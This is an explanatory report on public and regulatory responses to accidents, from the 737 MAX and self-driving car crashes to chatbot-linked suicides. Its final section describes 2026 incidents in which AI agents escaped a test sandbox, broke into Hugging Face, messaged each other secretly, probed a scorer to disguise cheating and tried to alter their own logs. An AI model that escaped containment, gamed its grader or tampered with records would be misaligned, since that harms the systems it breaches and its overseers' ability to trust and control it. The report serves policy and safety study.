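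The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. The new software compares readings from two sensors and limits how often and how far MCAS can act. Pilots must now train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had originally tried to avoid. European regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021 after their own review. The final Ethiopian report came out almost two years later, so a return to service can depend more on a known cause and a checked repair than on a finished inquiry.

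| | R101 | *Hindenburg* | Comet | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 48 | 36 | 56 in the 1954 crashes | 346 in two crashes |
| Stated purpose | Connect the empire | Fast ocean travel and German prestige | Lead the world in jet travel | Lower costs for airlines |
| Cause | Probable | Probable | Reproduced in a tank | Found in flight data |
| Repair | None tested | Helium, which Germany couldn't get | Stronger cabin | New software and training |
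| Alternative | Airplanes | Ships, then airplanes | Propeller aircraft, then other jets | Few spare aircraft |
| Outcome, from 1 (no change) to 5 (halt) | 5 | 5 | 3, but 5 for the Comet 1 | 3 |

The MAX killed far more people than the other three and had the least inspiring purpose, yet it returned to service and sold well. Airlines had little choice but to wait for it, because Airbus had already sold several years' production of its competing aircraft. The pandemic also made the last months of the grounding less costly, since airlines had many idle aircraft.

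The accidents seem to have made the FAA quicker to act. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the agency grounded similar aircraft the next day.

### Whether inquiries change people's minds

These cases show what governments and airlines did after an inquiry, but not whether the inquiry changed public opinion. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) tested this in two experiments with 474 British citizens. Everyone read an invented news story about a harmful drug that the health department had approved and then been slow to withdraw.

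In one experiment, half of the participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to lead a public inquiry. Political scientists had suggested that such an appointment would protect the minister by making him seem to share the public's concern. Reading about it had no detectable effect on how much participants blamed him.

In the other experiment, participants read a verdict on the affair that either cleared the department or criticized it. Some were told that the verdict came from the judge's inquiry. Others were told that the same words came from a politician, either the minister clearing the department or the opposition leader criticizing it. Participants then rated the verdict's credibility, meaning how unbiased they thought it was, on a ten-point scale.

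| Source | Credibility when it cleared the department | Credibility when it criticized the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

People found a judge much more credible than a politician when the judge criticized the government, but hardly more credible than the minister when the judge cleared it. The verdict also affected blame, which averaged 6.97 among people who read that the department had acted reasonably and 7.69 among those who read that it had not. This effect did not differ significantly depending on who gave the verdict.

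Sulitzeanu-Kenan saw the same pattern in the 2003 Hutton Inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert. Commentators praised Lord Hutton's independence during the hearings, then ridiculed him when his report largely cleared the government.

This distrust may be partly reasonable, since an investigator chosen by a minister may have more reason to clear the minister's department than to criticize it. But participants also thought the critical verdict described this particular story more accurately, so the gap might have been smaller with another story. The sample was also not representative of the British public. The experiments measured blame and credibility, which can affect tolerance, but they did not measure tolerance directly by asking, for example, whether the government should stop approving new drugs.

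Later research also suggests that an inquiry's conclusions matter more than its procedure. Using a national panel survey, *Form and content* (2016) found that the content of an inquiry's report strongly and consistently predicted whether people considered its findings legitimate, while only some features of the inquiry's design did. Inquiries also don't seem to make the public forget. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Scything the grass* (2007) followed news coverage of 40 British events and found that it faded no faster when the government appointed an inquiry.

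A physical demonstration in a technical investigation may give people a reason to believe a finding even if they don't trust the person who reports it. The experiments couldn't show this advantage. The Comet court cleared the manufacturer, the kind of verdict that participants distrusted, but people could also see the split cabin.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

British ministers still decide whether to hold a public inquiry, even into institutions they are responsible for, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*. American aviation avoids this problem with a permanent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The commissions on Three Mile Island and *Challenger*, by contrast, existed only because a president appointed them.

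Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975. A regulator that investigates an accident may have to decide whether its own rules or inspectors helped cause it, but the NTSB has no rules to defend. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, though it can't force the FAA to adopt those recommendations. After the MAX crashes, for example, it recommended that the FAA reconsider its assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once.

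The board is less separate from manufacturers. It needs their technical knowledge, so it lets them help gather evidence, but its own staff write the analysis. Lawyers can't use the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide evidence from it.

### An accident investigator for AI

Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, one that can get access without a developer's cooperation, is not funded by developers, and has the power to publish its findings. They also want a no-fault reporting system like aviation's, which lets crews report mistakes and near misses. Developers now often investigate themselves, as OpenAI did after the July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

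*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives a more detailed plan. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security, for instance by showing that it can't help an amateur attack a power grid. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to tell a government agency about it within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model and the developer's records, identify the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

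Including near misses follows the practice of other industries. Nuclear operators, for example, must report some failures of backup systems even when they didn't need the backup. But the definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim they never made. Ortega suggests the agency could review the arguments before release to prevent this. The plan also covers only models that developers have released to the public, so it wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach, which involved agents still under evaluation.

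A more basic weakness is that the plan gives one agency both the NTSB's job and the FAA's. If an accident happened after a developer followed the agency's orders, the agency would have to investigate its own orders. Two separate bodies would avoid this, but they would compete for the few experts who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that make them.

An AI failure may be easier to reproduce than an air crash. The Farnborough engineers had a single used Comet with its own history, while investigators of an AI accident could run exact copies of the model thousands of times from the same starting point. This would show how often the failure occurs, but not necessarily why. Ortega noted in 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model had produced a particular output. Without an explanation, a repair would also be hard to check, because a retrained model might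 pass the test the original failed and still fail in a slightly different situation.

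## Deaths linked to self-driving cars and chatbots

AI products have already played a part in people's deaths, so researchers can study what people forgive in real cases as well as hypothetical ones. Self-driving cars are a good test of whether purpose matters because a car that kills a pedestrian causes the harm it was supposed to prevent. Crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, and the companies that build self-driving cars say they will prevent many of those deaths. Chatbots are a useful contrast because companies offer them for companionship, entertainment or general help.

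### How safe a self-driving car has to be

People want self-driving cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China, asking some only about human-driven cars and the rest only about self-driving cars. Participants said whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of participants to accept the risk.

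*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports a similar result from a survey of 549 people in South Korea. Half of them accepted about 10 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. The actual rate in South Korea was 85, about eight times the rate they called acceptable for human-driven cars, so surveys like this probably exaggerate how much safety people will insist on in practice. In a separate experiment, 292 Chinese students accepted less risk from a self-driving car than from a human-driven car with the same safety record, because they trusted it less, not because they found it more frightening.

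American surveys suggest that people reject self-driving cars that are slightly safer than the average driver partly because they think their own driving is safer still. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. They asked half how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same about a human ride-share driver. Of those asked about self-driving cars, only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer. Across both groups, the typical respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

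In another experiment, with 1,925 people, the researchers tried to correct this overconfidence by telling half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants then rated themselves lower and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

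British surveys from 2024 and 2025 also found that people expect a high level of safety from self-driving cars. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 37% of 1,000 people said they would use a self-driving car that was as safe as a careful and competent driver, the standard in British law. The share rose to 57% for a slightly safer car and to about three-quarters for a much safer one.

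### When a promise of safety backfires

Shariff and colleagues suspect that companies worsen the public reaction to accidents by promising safety. They cite experiments on betrayal in which people awarded more damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to victims of one caused by a refrigerator. Participants judged the smoke alarm's failure more harshly because it is meant to protect people. The share of Americans who were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. The timing is consistent with a sense of betrayal, but the polls can't show whether people felt betrayed or only frightened.

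Before an accident, though, a promise of safety seems to win support. In a British survey from February 2025, Suraci found that almost twice as many people supported self-driving cars that would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as supported ones that would make no difference. The two findings are compatible because a promise can win support at first and make people angrier later, as the research on corporate hypocrisy would predict.

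In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), members of the British public distrusted information directly from manufacturers and put the most trust in independent certification and results from real roads. They also tended to set a standard that no car can meet, assuming that a careful and competent driver would have avoided nearly any accident described to them.

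### Who gets the blame

A human in the driver's seat can reduce the blame placed on the company. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate blame from 0 to 100 for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. When a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, the car or its maker scored 75.6. When the car made the same mistake but a human backup driver also failed to act, the score was 59.5. In the first two experiments, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine when both were at fault. The gap was only 2.6 points in the largest experiment, which had 2,000 participants, so its size is uncertain.

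*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that such a person protects the company by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar role, since early news reports focused on their mistakes and said little about the confusing control room. People may even shift blame this way knowingly. In an experiment in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, although they recognized that the driver had become less able to prevent the crash.

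Without a human driver, more of the blame goes to the company. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) found that people given accounts of accidents with few details blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers. The 2,647 participants also assigned a lot of blame to others connected with the self-driving car, such as its manufacturer. Three experiments in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal maneuver. But *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on who had broken a rule, whether human or machine.

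Advertising can shift blame back to the manufacturer. In *What would I see in court?*, Stewart and Gallegos (2025) described four failures of a self-driving feature to 403 Americans and asked what difference it would make if commercials had told drivers they could stop watching the road. In three of the four cases, most respondents said they would blame the manufacturer more. The question is somewhat leading, but a Florida jury reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. It found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using the company's Autopilot system and reaching for his phone, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

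### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving.

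The backup driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, an outcome that fits Elish's argument well.

Uber stopped its tests after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. Uber cooperated with the NTSB and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, at low speeds and with two employees in each car. In 2019 it asked the research organization RAND how a company could establish that self-driving cars were acceptably safe, according to RAND's *Safe Enough*. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit over to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company. The unit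 was losing a lot of money, and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023 it placed newspaper advertisements that said "Humans are terrible drivers." On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

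Cruise showed a video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said it had not seen the dragging and learned of it later from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with the video and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. The firm blamed bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

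The department let Cruise keep operating after the accident. Over the next three weeks, it learned about the dragging and what Cruise had left out. On October 24 it suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business because of its cost and the growing competition.

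Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the best safety record of the three. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, it found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported. That makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by this measure, more than the four to five times that people in China and South Korea required, though their requirement was for deaths. Waymo has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and would be expected to have only about three over that distance.

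On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of the company's cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million rides a week.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
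|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Pedestrian killed | Pedestrian dragged and seriously injured | Cars entered a closed freeway |
| Human in the driver's seat | Yes | No | No |
| Dispute over candor | Not a major one | Yes | Not a major one |
| First official response | Testing suspended in one state | Driverless permits suspended | Barred from freeways |
| Outcome, from 1 (no change) to 5 (halt) | 3, then sold | 5 | 4, as of late November 2026 |

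The severity of the harm does not explain these outcomes. The company whose car killed someone resumed testing within nine months, while the company whose victim survived never recovered its driverless business. Stated purpose doesn't explain them either, because all three companies said their cars would make roads safer.

Candor best explains how regulators treated Cruise, because they punished the company when they learned it had left out information. But Waymo was open and still faced restrictions when its cars' behavior suggested that something worse could happen. Candor explains less about whether a program lasts. Uber and Cruise ended their programs when their owners no longer wanted to pay for them, while Waymo had a wealthy parent company, a better record and many regular customers. Uber's backup driver may also have protected the company by taking much of the blame.

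Americans are still uncomfortable with self-driving cars despite the technology's good results. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, even as the service spread. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* reports a national survey in which more than 60% of respondents said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car. About 85% expected drivers to lose their jobs to such cars, a concern that a better safety record would not address.

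### Suicides linked to chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

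Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In court it denied causing his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too quickly and making it too agreeable. Four of these suits concerned suicides, three of them by adults.

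OpenAI's defense shifts some of the responsibility to the user, and jurors may do the same. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving AI, such as a bad weight-loss plan and a voice-cloning scam. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how this was calculated. None of the cases involved a suicide, and jurors may be much less willing to blame a child who has died.

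Nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With so many users, some will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on them, and it may persuade others to get help. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident counts alone can't show whether a product is more dangerous or just more widely used. Chatbot companies publish nothing as useful as the collision and mileage reports that California requires from self-driving companies.

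The families have records of the conversations, so the lawsuits do not depend on such counts. The records can show what a chatbot told someone in distress and whether its safeguards worked, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### Laws about features and users

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

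Lawmakers took a similar approach to that of the companies.

| Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Bans AI therapy, but lets licensed therapists use AI for support tasks |
| New York, in force November 2025 | Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not human |
| California, in force January 2026 | Similar duties, plus break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors |
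| Australia, codes in force March 2026 | Services must keep children away from sexual and self-harm content |
| GUARD Act, proposed in the US Senate in October 2025 | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks |

None of these measures orders a company to withdraw or retrain a model. California passed a separate law on frontier models in September 2025, but it concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

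Lawmakers left the models alone partly because a model that talks to a lonely teenager also writes software and summarizes documents. Withdrawing it would affect millions of people who use it for other things, while an age limit affects far fewer. Regulators made a similar choice when they restricted Elevidys to patients who could walk. Restrictions for children are also politically easy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, but the national law he proposed to override them would exempt child safety laws.

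Grieving parents who were willing to speak publicly probably made a difference as well. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 AI incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and found that companies were no more accountable when people could identify them. Deepfakes, whose makers are often unknown, produced the most demand for new laws. The study also found tentative evidence that organizations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did. The chatbot cases may have gone differently because the victims included children, whose parents could sue and testify.

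Illinois banned AI therapy, while New York and California let chatbots offer friendship or romance if they follow certain rules. Therapy is arguably the better purpose, yet it faced the stricter law. People already expect therapists to have training and a license, so a company that claims to treat patients gives lawmakers a reason to hold it to the same standard.

The focus on children leaves a gap, since three of the four people whose suicides led to the November lawsuits were adults. Age limits would not have protected them, although crisis protocols might have. OpenAI itself made the clearest change to a model when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it. The company had tried to replace the model the previous August, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them objected. Some had grown attached to its warmth, which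 the families' lawyers said had made it dangerous.

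## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the political response

The lawsuits over chatbots and self-driving cars concern deaths and serious injuries, but the AI accident that seems to have alarmed Congress most in 2026 hurt nobody. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress had proposed several laws, OpenAI had paused part of its training, and a Senate subcommittee had opened an inquiry. Research on accidents as signals would predict this response, because the breach suggested that a leading AI company could not contain its own models.

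### How the breach became public

During a test of their hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, the models exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape an isolated environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and data its customers use, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

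The intrusion peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on July 21.

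OpenAI admitted its role a day after finding evidence of it, which compares well with Cruise's conduct after its car dragged a pedestrian. But OpenAI's first account was somewhat flattering. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but did not mention that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The company also called the most capable model involved "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for the public.

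OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know how extensively the agents were communicating. They fixed the faults they had found and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

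This closely matches what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. It also resembles the Comet's return to service after the Elba crash, when engineers had repaired many things without knowing the cause.

### Bills within days

Congress seemed to react quickly. On July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up pre-release testing of frontier models and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Six House members from both parties proposed security audits by independent, accredited auditors.

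The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

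The posted draft of the act, however, is dated July 13, three days before anyone outside Hugging Face and its attackers could have known of the breach. Warner's bill is also very unlikely to have been a response, since it came on the same day as the disclosure. The breach gave these lawmakers a vivid argument for policies they already favored, which is how Boin and colleagues expect people to use a crisis.

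A kill switch would also have helped little in July until someone knew to use it. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days before OpenAI's alert. The bill's reporting rules might have helped more, since they would give the government a reason to investigate smaller failures such as the outage.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office gave a second reason for the bill, writing that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were so good at hacking that the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut them down. If that is right, the government was already willing to stop a commercial AI system because of what it could do, and lacked only a law written for that purpose.

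### OpenAI pauses training

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, remained on hold. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

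OpenAI also tightened its rules. Other AI models now monitor the models in training and testing, which adds about 20% to the computing needed for some of the work. Staff must pause the run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

The breach made the pause easier to justify, but it may not have been the main reason for it. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the breach, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its internal policy already required it to pause development at that level, even without a breach.

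Despite the new safeguards, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It then resumed frontier training with no live internet access. This is step three on the scale of outcomes, a return under tighter rules, although the company wrote the rules itself. OpenAI halted only the prototype behind the breach, deactivating it and locking away its weights.

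### Who investigated the breach

OpenAI ran the main investigation, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and hired or invited outsiders to help with parts of it. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike's role as validating key findings and advising on changes. CrowdStrike was a useful check on the facts, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser.

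METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, were more independent and took no payment. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

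METR and Redwood's main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They had already worked out, within hours, how to produce answers by cheating. This corrected OpenAI's first account, given on July 21, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Some agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions.

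This motive is more disturbing than wanting to look up answers, since it involves tampering with evidence. But Greenblatt (2026) noted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

OpenAI set narrow limits on what two outside groups, METR and Redwood, could examine. They looked only at July 7 to July 13, although agents had been communicating without permission since May and were still attacking OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the quality of its investigation or the planned repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they could not confirm it.

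A good inquiry should also be fast and public. On August 26, five weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside researchers published a 91-page one. NASA's report came ten weeks after the Apollo 1 fire. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and admitted that earlier signals could have led it to act sooner.

OpenAI had been less forthcoming in July. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the long technical account from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short update.

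In August, critics still found gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents strayed from them. Forlini also noted that the report contained no code and none of the agents' real messages, though OpenAI quoted several in a summary on its website. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details". METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, but that assurance covers only METR's report.

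OpenAI identified causes that it can try to fix. It had unintentionally rewarded some kinds of cheating during training. Its models had also never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass.

Testing the repairs was the weakest part of the investigation. The September pause suggests that the first set of repairs was incomplete, and no outside group was responsible for checking them. METR has since urged companies to let independent researchers run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers could then try to reproduce a failure, as the Farnborough engineers did with the Comet.

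### The Senate inquiry, the lawsuit and the hearing

Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on September 10 and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

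Senators had concerns about AI beyond the breach. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had said he was resigning because AI companies cared more about beating one another than about safety. Hawley's letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. These warnings came from insiders and concerned much greater dangers than a stolen dataset, so they may have influenced Congress as much as the breach did.

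On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it broke the state's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

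Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. He said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, also used the term "warning shots".

Much of the discussion was about who should pay. Hawley said, "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that crimes such as hacking usually require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when an agent acts on its own. He suggested strict liability when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, meaning that a company would be responsible even if it had not been careless.

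Senator Andy Kim worried, with good reason, that many incidents never become public. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's models

In another breach, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

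The delay is bad for trust whatever its cause, because OpenAI either monitored too poorly to notice the breach for weeks or knew about it and withheld the information from a government. The prime minister's strong reaction to a breach with minor effects also fits the research on accidents as signals.

Anthropic had similar accidents. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

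The mistake partly excuses the models, but Anthropic did not rely on it. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Anthropic was examining its own models, so these findings need outside confirmation, though its criticism of the models makes the findings more believable.

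These disclosures made it harder to treat the Hugging Face breach as one careless company's mistake. Similarly, Boeing and the FAA could treat the first 737 MAX crash as an isolated failure only until the second crash.

### What became law

None of the new federal bills on advanced AI described here appears to have become law by early December 2026. The bills would lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

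The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban the development of AI far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

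Officials and private groups have therefore relied on older laws. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken a state law against deceptive trade practices, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Subpoenas OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack Investigation* (2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

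| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Secure AI Development Act | Needs a new law |
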